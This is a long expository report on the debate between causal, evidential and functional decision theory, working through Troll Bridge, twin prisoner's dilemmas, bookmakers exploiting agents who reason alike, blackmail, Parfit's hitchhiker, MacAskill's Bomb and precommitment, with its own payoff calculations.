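Demski had suspected for some time that the dispute between CDT and EDT was hollow. In *CDT=EDT?*, the introduction to a series of posts, he recalls that in mid-2017 he began to examine his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality and found grounds to reject them all. He came to argue that the two theories coincide in the cases that matter most. The Dutch book gave him a reason why they should coincide, and in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) he concludes that an agent's counterfactual values should equal its conditional ones.

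Demski once argued that this was a victory for EDT, but he stopped because of a problem called *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If it crosses because its own logic is inconsistent, though, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. It seems obvious that a sound agent should cross.

An EDT agent that reasons by proof can decide not to cross the bridge. It supposes that it could prove that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10 and never crosses.

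Demski compares this to the smoking lesion problem. The agent treats crossing as a symptom of an internal defect and stays put to avoid the symptom.

He avoids the problem by keeping the two values equal without calculating one from the other. An agent might simply hold that crossing is worth 10. When it supposes that it has a proof of disaster, its conditional value for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual value can stay at 10. It would then still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. This breaks the chain of reasoning that led to the proof, so there is no proof and the conditional value is also 10. The two values differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false, so a bookmaker never gets to sell the agent bets while they differ.

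Demski has no finished answer to how an agent would come to have matching values. He considers an agent that repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one. The agent starts out with the usual causal belief that two-boxing always yields $1 more. Whenever it takes one box and finds $10, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never sees the result of the choice it didn't make, so nothing corrects the mistake.

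Demski suggests that the agent score its hypotheses with bets that it refunds whenever it doesn't take the action they concern. A hypothesis that correctly predicts $10 for one box and $1 for two would then lose nothing on the choice not made, and its score would improve over time relative to that of the causal hypothesis. Ordinary conditional bets wouldn't work, because a proof that crossing is disastrous would change their prices and bring back the troll problem. Demski had not constructed a bet that avoids this. He also left open how such an agent would respond to the termite letter, and expected that problem to require updateless reasoning as well.

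## A bookmaker facing many agents who reason alike

Demski's bookmaker makes no forecasts, but he needs an agent that is unsure of its own choice. A bookmaker facing several agents who reason alike needs neither forecasts nor an unsure agent, because the agents' choices match each other as reliably as a good forecast would match them. CDT agents ignore this match when they choose, since none of them has a causal effect on the others.

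### Twins in separate rooms

The simplest case has two agents and no bookmaker. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and knows the other reasons exactly as she does. The table shows what the agent receives.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
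| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be a CDT agent's probability that her twin cooperates. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains that a causal intervention on one agent's act leaves p unchanged, even if the two are identical and deterministic. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 to her and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so both twins defect and get $1,000 each. An FDT agent reasons that if the reasoning she shares with her twin ended in "cooperate", both would get $1,000,000. Two FDT agents therefore cooperate, as do two EDT agents.

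*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that because a CDT agent's causal map omits her own decision function, she will always assume that her choice and her twin's are independent. This claim is too strong. A CDT agent may be certain that she and her twin will choose alike, and would bet on it if offered the chance. She leaves that knowledge out only when she compares her own options.

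Lewis showed in 1979 that the twins face a form of Newcomb's problem, in which cooperating corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. The unresolved dispute over Newcomb's problem therefore applies to the twins too. Given what her twin did, each CDT agent gained $1,000 by defecting, and both end up with more money than they started with.

### Kokotajlo's bookmaker

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against CDT with a case in which a human bookmaker deals with several very similar CDT agents and profits from their inability to coordinate. He said he was developing the idea into a paper called "CDT Agents are Exploitable". The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists the paper as an unpublished working draft from 2019, and it seems never to have been published. The agenda's section *Foundations of rational agency*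 nevertheless cites the draft as one reason for setting CDT aside. Without the details of the bets, readers cannot check how similar the agents have to be or whether they could have declined.

A reader replying to Demski's question in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* sketched a game of the same kind. Each agent in a large group answers "Sensible", which earns $1, or "Exceptional", which earns nothing. Everyone who gave the majority's answer then loses $2, and everyone else gains $2. If a CDT agent assigns probability q to the majority saying "Sensible", it values that answer at $3 − $4q and the other at $4q − $2. These values add up to $1, so at least one is always $0.50 or more. Agents who estimate q in the same way give the same answer, and each loses $1 or $2 overall. But the sketch leaves out whether the agents may refuse to play, and the game exploits them only if they can.

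### Red and blue tickets

The following example adds that option. It is original to this report, but its prices come from the Adversarial Offer. A bookmaker sells red and blue tickets for $1 each to 100 identical agents. Each agent may buy one ticket or none, and they all choose at the same time without communicating. A ticket pays $3 unless more than half of the agents bought that color. The agents know the rules, care only about how much money they make on average, and cannot randomize their choices.

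An agent's own ticket counts towards the total, so a red ticket is worthless to it if at least 50 of the other 99 agents buy red. Let r be its probability that this happens, and b its probability that at least 50 of the others buy blue. Both can't happen, since that would take 100 other agents, so r + b is at most 1. Then

CDT value of red = $3 × (1 − r) − $1 = $2 − $3r

CDT value of blue = $3 × (1 − b) − $1 = $2 − $3b

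The two values add up to at least $1, so at least one color is worth $0.50 or more, and a CDT agent buys a ticket. Because the agents have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, they all buy the same color. No ticket pays, every agent loses $1, and the bookmaker collects $100. He doesn't need to know which color they will choose, and he has no information that they lack.

These agents differ from the twins, to whom a causalist might compare them. The twins do badly together, although each twin's act is the best reply to what the other does. But if everyone else has bought red, buying red is the worst of an agent's three options. The agents also didn't need to coordinate to avoid the loss, because any of them could have kept its dollar by declining.

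As in the Adversarial Offer, none of the three options is ratifiable. Schwarz advises agents in that case to remain undecided. That advice helps here only if the undecided agents end up making different choices, but copies of a deterministic program with the same input will all make the same choice.

An FDT agent reasons that if its decision function returned "red", all 100 agents would buy red and it would lose $1. The same is true of blue, so it declines. If each agent has its own fair coin, FDT recommends tossing it to choose a color. The other 99 tosses always give one color at least 50 buyers, and that color is equally likely to be red or blue, so the expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The agents do better if each buys red 40 percent of the time, buys blue 40 percent of the time and otherwise declines. A majority for either color is then rare, and the average gain is about $1.55.

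If the agents have serial numbers, they can follow the policy "red if odd, blue if even". Exactly 50 buy each color, every ticket pays, and the bookmaker loses $200. CDT agents could also follow this policy if they already expected each other to, because each would then lose by switching. But CDT gives them no reason to start expecting it.

### How alike the agents must be

Real agents are rarely identical. Soares and Levinstein require only that the twin run a close approximation of the agent's algorithm. FDT has no general measure of similarity between algorithms, but the payoffs determine how strong the dependence must be to change the agent's choice.

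Let d be the amount by which an agent's decision to cooperate raises the probability that the other agent cooperates. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, cooperating costs $1,000 and brings an expected gain of d × $1,000,000, so an FDT agent cooperates if d is above 0.1 percentage points. If cooperating instead means paying $1 so that the other agent gets $2, d must be above 50 percentage points. FDT can therefore recommend cooperating in the first game with an agent whose decision is only weakly linked to one's own, and defecting in the second against an agent whose decision is linked much more strongly.

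Weak links between agents' choices can also add up when there are many agents. *Foundations of rational agency* retells a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people each reply to a letter with C or D. Answering C gives every other player $2, and answering D gives $5 to the player who chose it. Everyone gets $38 if all answer C and $5 if all answer D. Answering C pays off for a player if it raises each of the other 19 players' chances of answering C by more than about 13 percentage points, since 19 × $2 × 0.13 is roughly $5.

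Under the ticket rules, the bookmaker makes money only if at least 67 of the 100 agents buy the same color. Suppose an agent gives probability c to the hypothesis that the majority will choose as it does because they run the same function, and otherwise considers red and blue equally likely to win the majority. It then values a ticket under FDT at

$3 × (1 − c) / 2 − $1 = $0.50 − $1.50 × c

An FDT agent declines to buy a ticket if c is above one third. At exactly one third, it expects to be in the majority two-thirds of the time, the rate at which the bookmaker breaks even. When the links between agents are weaker than that, FDT agents buy tickets just as CDT agents do, and both make money.

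The bookmaker can still profit when the links between agents are weak by lowering the prize, just as the seller of boxes can when the forecast is weak. If agents land in the majority 60 percent of the time, a $1 ticket that pays $2.20 loses them an average of $1 − 0.4 × $2.20 = $0.12, while a CDT agent still expects to gain at least 10 cents from one of the colors.

A better objection is that the links between the agents' choices are uncertain. A bookmaker who overestimates how alike his customers are will lose money, and one who plays repeatedly may teach them to choose differently from one another. The reader who proposed the "Sensible" game expected that after enough losses the agents might split about evenly, and he would then have to stop. An FDT agent has a similar problem, since it may not know which of its thoughts the others share. A commenter on *Foundations of rational agency*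 noted that an agent's reasons for cooperating also matter, because other agents are more likely to share some reasons than others. If an agent cooperates because of an obscure argument, its choice is linked only to the choices of agents likely to think of that argument.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* finds no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to reach sufficiently similar bargaining procedures. This seriously weakens the hope that such systems will cooperate because they reason alike. It does less to protect CDT agents from the bookmaker, who only needs them to tend to pick the same color.

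An agent can also lose money by taking similarity into account in the wrong way. In Conitzer's case of two women who share a bank account and follow EDT, each accepts a losing bet because her acceptance is evidence that the other accepts too. He notes that this happens even if she is only 99 percent confident that the other would choose as she does. With his payoffs, a much weaker link is enough. Accepting is worth −2 + 6 × d more than declining, where d is now the amount by which her acceptance raises the probability that the other accepts, so she accepts whenever d is above one third.

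### Agents who know they differ

If one FDT agent joins 99 identical CDT agents at the ticket counter, its choice has no bearing on theirs. If it knows that they favor red, it should buy blue, for a gain of $2. If it doesn't know which color they favor, it correctly values either ticket at $0.50. The reader who devised the "Sensible" game called CDT agents "exceptionalists" because they act as if they had overestimated their ability to evade the majority. The single FDT agent reasons in the same way, but it is right to treat itself as an exception because the other agents don't share its decision procedure.

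CDT does better in the reverse case. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* describes one-shot prisoner's dilemmas among 99 agents that follow logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and UDT, and one that follows CDT. The agents can't see each other's code. The 99 have to cooperate with everyone, or they would defect against each other, while the CDT agent can defect against all of them. If each pair plays once with the twins' payoffs, the CDT agent gets $1,001,000 per game and the others average about $990,000.

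Arbital answers with a story about a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, a predictor bombed an orphanage if the logical agents' algorithm would output "pick it up". A CDT agent can take the money with no such consequence, but a logical agent can't. Similarly, if one of the 99 logical agents decided to defect, the other 98 would too, and that agent's winnings would fall to $1,000 per game. This explains why it should keep cooperating, but much as Joyce defends two-boxers, by saying that they did well with what was available to them. The CDT agent's advantage also depends on CDT agents being rare, since 100 of them would get only $1,000 each per game.

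### Copies of a program

Agents who reason exactly alike are hard to find among people but easy to create with software. Kokotajlo said he would bet that a highly intelligent AI system that stubbornly followed CDT would "fail spectacularly", perhaps because a clever bookmaker exploited it. He added that the same was arguably true of every other decision theory he had seen, though for different reasons.

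Programs can depend on each other without being copies. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots with different limits can cooperate with each other. Neither one's output causes the other's, so by causal reasoning either would gain by defecting. But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it, because FairBot cooperates only with opponents it has proved will cooperate. A causal decision theorist who writes programs can still approve of FairBot, since the code she writes affects what an opponent reads. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about what the program should do once it is running.

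Copies of a language model with the same instructions have the same probability of cooperating, but they may still act differently because the model chooses its words partly at random. If a model picked red tickets 80 percent of the time, the bookmaker would collect a total of $100 from 100 copies and pay out about $60.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment with copies of Kimi K2.6, a language model. A copy that cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other copy 2. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 8 of the 16 cooperated, the cooperators averaged about −0.07 points and the defectors about 1.07. Training therefore favored defection, even though the group would average 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if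 all defected. The scoring method evaluates each answer while holding the others fixed, much as a CDT agent evaluates its options while holding other agents' choices fixed.

After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from supporting only EDT to supporting only CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with none before training. The researchers chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and they had no good estimate of how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

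## Threats and promises by a party who moves first

A CDT agent makes the best causal response to whatever has already happened. Someone who knows this and moves first can work out the agent's response to each of her possible moves, then choose the move whose response suits her best. Knowing that the agent follows CDT and what it wants is usually enough to predict its responses well, without a brain scan or a copy of its code.

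*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) illustrates the effect with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $100, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. A CDT responder accepts an offer of $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this keeps $99. If the proposer knew that the responder would reject anything below $40, she would offer $40. The responder therefore gains from being expected to reject low offers, even though actually rejecting one never makes him richer. In practice, people reject lopsided offers, and proposers learn to make fairer ones.

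### A blackmailer who cannot turn back

Soares and Fallenstein turned this advantage into a problem called Mechanical Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue against both CDT and EDT. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

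The program makes the threat believable. If the blackmailer had to publish the information herself, she would have no reason to do so after the agent refused, since publishing it would cost her $1,000,000 too. By starting a program that she can't stop, she leaves the final choice to the agent.

When the demand arrives, a CDT agent can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so it pays. An EDT agent also pays, because it already knows the program is running, and refusing would be evidence of a much larger loss. The blackmailer foresees this and targets both. An FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision function returned "refuse" for this demand. The blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and never started the program, so refusing costs nothing and paying costs $1,000. The FDT agent would refuse, so it never receives the demand.

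The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can decline without losing anything, but this agent faces ruin if it declines once the program is running. It could have kept its $1,000 only by being disposed to decline, so the case counts as exploitation only if one judges the agent's policy. Joyce's defense of the two-boxer applies if one judges only the agent's last act.

### How accurate the blackmailer must be

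Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who always targets agents that would pay, but has a 0.0009 probability of mistakenly targeting one that would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the demand, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011 percent. They seem to have meant 0.11 percent, because refusing would cost only $110 on average at the lower rate and $1,100 at the higher one.

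They don't work out what happens if the blackmailer is equally likely to be wrong about payers and refusers. The following calculation is this report's own. If she is right with probability r, then

average cost of paying = r × $1,000

average cost of refusing = (1 − r) × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy when r is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent.

| Blackmailer's accuracy | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing |
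|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 |

An FDT agent would therefore pay a blackmailer who is right 99 percent of the time, just as a CDT agent would. That accuracy is more than enough for FDT to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so FDT protects against threats in far fewer cases than the blackmail problem with a perfect predictor suggests. An FDT agent would also pay a less accurate blackmailer more, up to about $10,100 at 99 percent accuracy but only up to about $100 at 99.99 percent.

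The blackmailer's own losses may restrain her, because she also loses $1,000,000 each time she wrongly targets a refuser. If she is right 99 percent of the time and demands $1,000, she profits only if more than about 91 percent of her potential victims would pay. She would give up if enough of them were known to refuse. The table leaves this effect out because it treats her error rate as fixed. An FDT agent that expected her to study agents like itself and adapt would have a further reason to refuse.

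### A promise to a driver

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a promise instead of a threat. A traveler is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

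In the city, a CDT traveler has nothing more to gain from the driver, so he would keep his money. An EDT traveler would too, since he already knows he is safe. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT traveler includes the driver's judgment in his calculation even after he has reached the city. If she is equally accurate about honest and dishonest travelers, the average costs are

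policy of paying = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

policy of not paying = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

The traveler therefore pays. With these stakes, paying is the better policy whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 percent, whereas refusing the blackmailer requires an accuracy of 99.9 percent. The thresholds differ because the traveler gives up $1,000 to improve his chance of avoiding a million-dollar loss, while an agent that refuses blackmail risks a million-dollar loss to save $1,000. FDT's advice to keep promises therefore depends much less on the predictor's accuracy than its advice to resist threats does.

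The CDT traveler isn't exploited. Nobody takes his money, and the driver loses a $1,000 fare when she leaves him behind. He is worse off because he can't make a bargain that would have benefited them both. The blackmailer, by contrast, gains exactly what the CDT agent pays her.

Being able to make the bargain doesn't guarantee good terms. If the driver names her price first and refuses to haggle, an FDT traveler would agree to anything below about $989,900, because paying is better than a 99 percent chance of dying. The driver can't charge a CDT traveler anything in the city. The FDT traveler still does much better than the CDT traveler because he survives, but the driver can take most of the gain unless she expects him to refuse a high price.

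Many people think the traveler should pay but would take both boxes in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure. In each, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterward. They suggest that people judge the cases differently because of how the stories are told, or because cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

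That explanation can also support CDT, since morality may be the only reason to pay. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes a case with no driver. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9 percent accuracy wakes you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. FDT recommends cutting off the leg if waking is valuable enough. If the traveler should pay merely because people who pay get rescued, the same reasoning implies that you should cut off your leg. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg is probably moved by gratitude or honesty, and a CDT agent can have those motives too.

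### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT tells agents to accept disasters they could easily avoid. In one example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in such a situation again. FDT says to refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer prevent it.

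In 2022 a commenter replied that FDT would pay if the demand was small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. This is correct and considerably narrows the example. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. Schwarz answered that such a blackmailer is still possible, so the commenter had shown only that the example needs a very reliable one. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

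Schwarz and another commenter worked out a case with much smaller sums. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9. She convinces him that she would have paid him only $10, but had worked out beforehand that FDT would tell him to return the $9, which amused her so much that she paid $20. An FDT agent in Fred's position returns the $9, because ending up with $11 is better than $10, while a CDT agent keeps all $20.

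If Alice's story is true, Fred is $1 better off than if she had expected him to refuse, so he hasn't lost by being an FDT agent. If she made it up on Friday, he has given away $9. Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent needs to check such stories about why someone treated it well in the past, and this will often be hard.

### A bomb in plain view

The best-known example of this kind is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are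 the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behavior again.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left. If your decision function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in the box, saving you $100. A policy of taking Left kills you with a probability of one in a trillion trillion. According to Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Left is therefore the right choice unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. This is hard to fault as a comparison of policies, because people accept far greater risks for much less than $100. But the person choosing can see the bomb, so their risk from taking Left is no longer small.

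MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what the world is like and what each option would give you, you should take the option that gives you the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it. The principle implies that a selfish traveler in the hitchhiker case should not pay once he reaches the cash machine, because he knows that paying will leave him $1,000 poorer and bring him nothing. Anyone who thinks he should pay must therefore reject the principle or allow exceptions to it. Bomb makes the same conflict more vivid because following the policy leads to a painful death instead of a $1,000 loss.

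FDT's defenders can't easily dismiss Bomb as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem they have found. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. The predictor in Bomb responds to the agent's choice of box, not to the theory behind it, so Bomb seems as fair as Newcomb's problem.

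### Judging the choice by its prior odds

Demski defends taking Left in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He argues that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it. In Bomb, agents who would take Left see a bomb only when the predictor errs, which almost never happens. Their policy is the best one under the probabilities that define the problem. Demski compares someone who complains about the rare death to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

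The gambler has already lost his money when he learns the result, but the person looking at the bomb hasn't lost anything yet and can still pay $100 to avoid it. A closer comparison would be a gambler who sees the losing number come up and can still withdraw his stake for a small fee. Hardly anyone in that position would leave the stake in just because the bet had been a good one.

MacAskill offers another objection to judging choices by prior probabilities. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. MacAskill says that if you judge by your earlier beliefs, you should still order avocado. Demski replies that you should use the earlier beliefs to compare policies, and that "order whichever one I turn out to like" was the best policy even then. The reply succeeds because the best policy, as with Dai's urn, already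 uses what the agent learns.

Demski also describes the disagreement using the game-theoretic idea of a subgame, the part of a game that remains after some moves have been made. CDT requires a strategy that is best in every subgame, including the one that begins with the bomb in the box, while UDT requires only that the strategy be best from the start. A first mover can therefore control a CDT agent by choosing which subgame it will face. But this difference doesn't explain why someone already in the worst subgame should care how good the strategy looked at the start.

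A realistic agent would also doubt the story. One commenter on MacAskill's critique says that if you saw the bomb, you would more likely be misinformed about the predictor than unlucky. Such doubts can change what FDT recommends. Suppose you consider burning to death as bad as losing $10 million, and think there is a chance q that the bomb would be in Left whatever you chose. A policy of taking Left then costs q × $10 million on average, so FDT recommends Right if q is above 1 in 100,000. Almost anyone would have at least that much doubt about a dead stranger's note. FDT would therefore rarely recommend that a real person burn to death, but MacAskill's objection concerns what it recommends when there is no such doubt.

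### You might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) offers another defense. Neal uses the idea that you may be the predictor's simulation for Newcomb's problem, and the paper applies it to Bomb. If you are the simulation, choosing Left prevents the real person from facing a bomb.

Wei Dai showed in 2019 that this defense depends on what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb and you do, you know you are the real person and the predictor has erred, so you should take Right, which UDT also recommends. If the simulation does see a bomb, you can't tell which of the two you are, but a person who cares only about himself would still take Right. If he is the simulation, it will end as soon as he chooses, so his choice makes no difference to him, and if he is real, Left will kill him. UDT requires an agent to care about its copies. It can't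 represent this kind of selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

Someone answered that even a selfish person would want to bind himself to Left before opening his eyes. Dai replied that the selfish person could point out that he hadn't done so, and Dai didn't know how to answer him unless such selfishness is somehow mistaken. Dai thought this was a problem for UDT as a theory for people, who plausibly are selfish in this way, but not for AI designers, who needn't build such selfishness into their systems.

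Bentham's Bulldog adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows he is real. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* restates the problem without mentioning a simulation. In this version, Right contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, Left visibly contains a real bomb, and the predictor has forecast what you would do on seeing this. FDT still recommends Left, so its defenders need an argument that works without simulations.

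### Ransomware

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to release it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the criminal also wastes his effort and risks arrest. He therefore predicts the company's response and attacks only if he expects it to pay, so he almost never attacks a company known to refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times he attacks such a company by mistake, and its policy then requires it to accept the loss. The post says that critics judge the refusal in that rare case while defenders judge the policy as a whole, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct.

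The comparison makes FDT's advice look more familiar, since firms and governments do adopt policies of never paying ransoms. It also adds two features that Bomb lacks. A real company expects other criminals to hear how it responded, so even a CDT company may refuse in order to discourage them, whereas the agent in Bomb is the last person in the universe and has nobody left to discourage. The criminal also has a reason to spare refusers, while the predictor in Bomb has no stated motive. Without these features, the original disagreement remains over whether a policy's past advantages give someone a reason to follow it when it can no longer bring any.

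### A father who used the same theory

Schwarz describes another case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents lead much worse lives than CDT agents. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his position treats his own existence as settled, has no children and is happier.

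How strongly FDT favors having children depends on the values and probabilities involved. Suppose a miserable life is worth half as much to the man as a happy one, and not existing is worth nothing. FDT then recommends having children only if recommending against it would have cut his chance of existing by more than half. Schwarz's description allows for an effect that large, so the objection holds, but a weak resemblance between father and son would not be enough to produce it.

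Some defenders reply that the story is impossible. If having children made the father miserable too, he would have had them only if his own existence had depended on the same choice by his father, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answers that the son needs only a reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Even if that belief were false, the son would still have to decide what to do.

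Heighn objects that the problem is unfair because the father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows. A CDT son risks nothing by staying childless, since his father's choice doesn't depend on CDT. In Heighn's corrected version, the father followed the same theory as the son. FDT sons then exist and are miserable, while CDT sons mostly don't exist. Omnizoid replies in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that a son who is already deciding does better by following CDT, which lets him stay childless.

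Heighn's correction makes the comparison more even but brings back the dispute over Bomb. Heighn counts the sons who were never born, while Omnizoid compares only those who are there to choose. Calling Schwarz's original unfair also requires a clear account of fairness, which FDT's defenders lack. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this difficulty and give an example. If someone punishes everybody who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. They regard this as unfair but don't know a principled way to turn it into an equivalent problem for another theory. Schwarz adds that a causalist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too.

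### Binding oneself beforehand

A CDT agent that can commit itself early enough gets much of FDT's protection. Committing to refuse before a perfect blackmailer makes her forecast would cause her to leave the agent alone, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to make that commitment. In the desert, a CDT traveler could still commit himself after the driver arrived, as long as she hadn't yet judged his honesty. Since her judgment is 99 percent accurate, the commitment would be worth $990,000 − $10,990 = $979,010 to him.

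If the blackmailer mistakenly targets a CDT agent that has committed not to pay, the agent would spend up to $999,000 to escape the commitment so that it could pay her. She can foresee this, so only a commitment that the agent can't undo will deter her. An FDT agent needs no such commitment. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it wouldn't want to switch to CDT even after receiving the demand.

The other limit on commitment is that it can come too late. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, so a CDT agent that binds itself today would bind itself to take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a single general commitment, made as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The post argues that people needn't worry about committing too late, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail to matter. This is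 plausible for people but less so for a program, since somebody may have studied a copy from before it made the commitment.

An agent that keeps the general commitment also takes Left in Bomb. The post accepts this and describes the agent weeping in front of the box, reaching for the other and finding that it can't betray its past self. So a CDT agent can't use commitment to get the benefits of FDT without the costs.

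MacAskill prefers to judge the commitment and the later act separately. Global CDT, as he calls it, applies CDT to characters and rules as well as acts, so it may be right to become someone who refuses blackmail even though paying is the right act once the demand arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to commit to something, it should also be rational to act as if one had already committed to it. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wanted. MacAskill answers that this depends on her surroundings. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would hope she followed a different theory.

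Global CDT has the advantage of explaining why both paying and refusing can seem right, since under this theory it can be right to be a refuser even when the act of refusing is wrong. But nobody facing a blackmailer who predicts accurately can both be a refuser and pay, because a person who will pay when the time comes never really became a refuser.

Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants instead of how it chooses. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay her, and one that cares about other people would pay the driver. In the desert, gratitude worth more than $1,000 to the agent is enough to make it pay. Mechanical Blackmail requires pride worth more than $999,000, and a CDT agent that proud would also refuse a blackmailer who is right 99 percent of the time, although refusing her costs it $10,000 on average. An FDT agent would pay her. Pride is therefore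 a cruder defense than FDT, but it requires no theory of logical counterfactuals.

A victim's pride, prior commitment or use of FDT deters a blackmailer only if her choice depends on what she expects the victim to do. If she has already committed herself to starting the program against everyone, a victim known to refuse loses $1,000,000.

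## Two agents who each try to commit first

When both sides choose policies and each can predict the other, either may try to be the one to whom the other adapts.

Suppose a proposer and a responder play the Ultimatum Game over $10, and the proposer must offer a whole number of dollars, at least $1. A responder known to refuse less than $5 gets $5 from a proposer who adapts to that policy, but nothing from one who has committed to offering $1 whatever her policy. The table gives the responder's gain first and the proposer's second.

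| Responder's policy | Proposer adapts | Proposer has committed to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse less than $5 | $5 and $5 | $0 and $0 |
| Accept any offer | $1 and $9 | $1 and $9 |

Let c be the responder's probability that the proposer has committed, and suppose c doesn't depend on her policy. Refusing low offers is worth $5 × (1 − c) and accepting everything is worth $1, so an FDT responder refuses low offers if c is below 80 percent.

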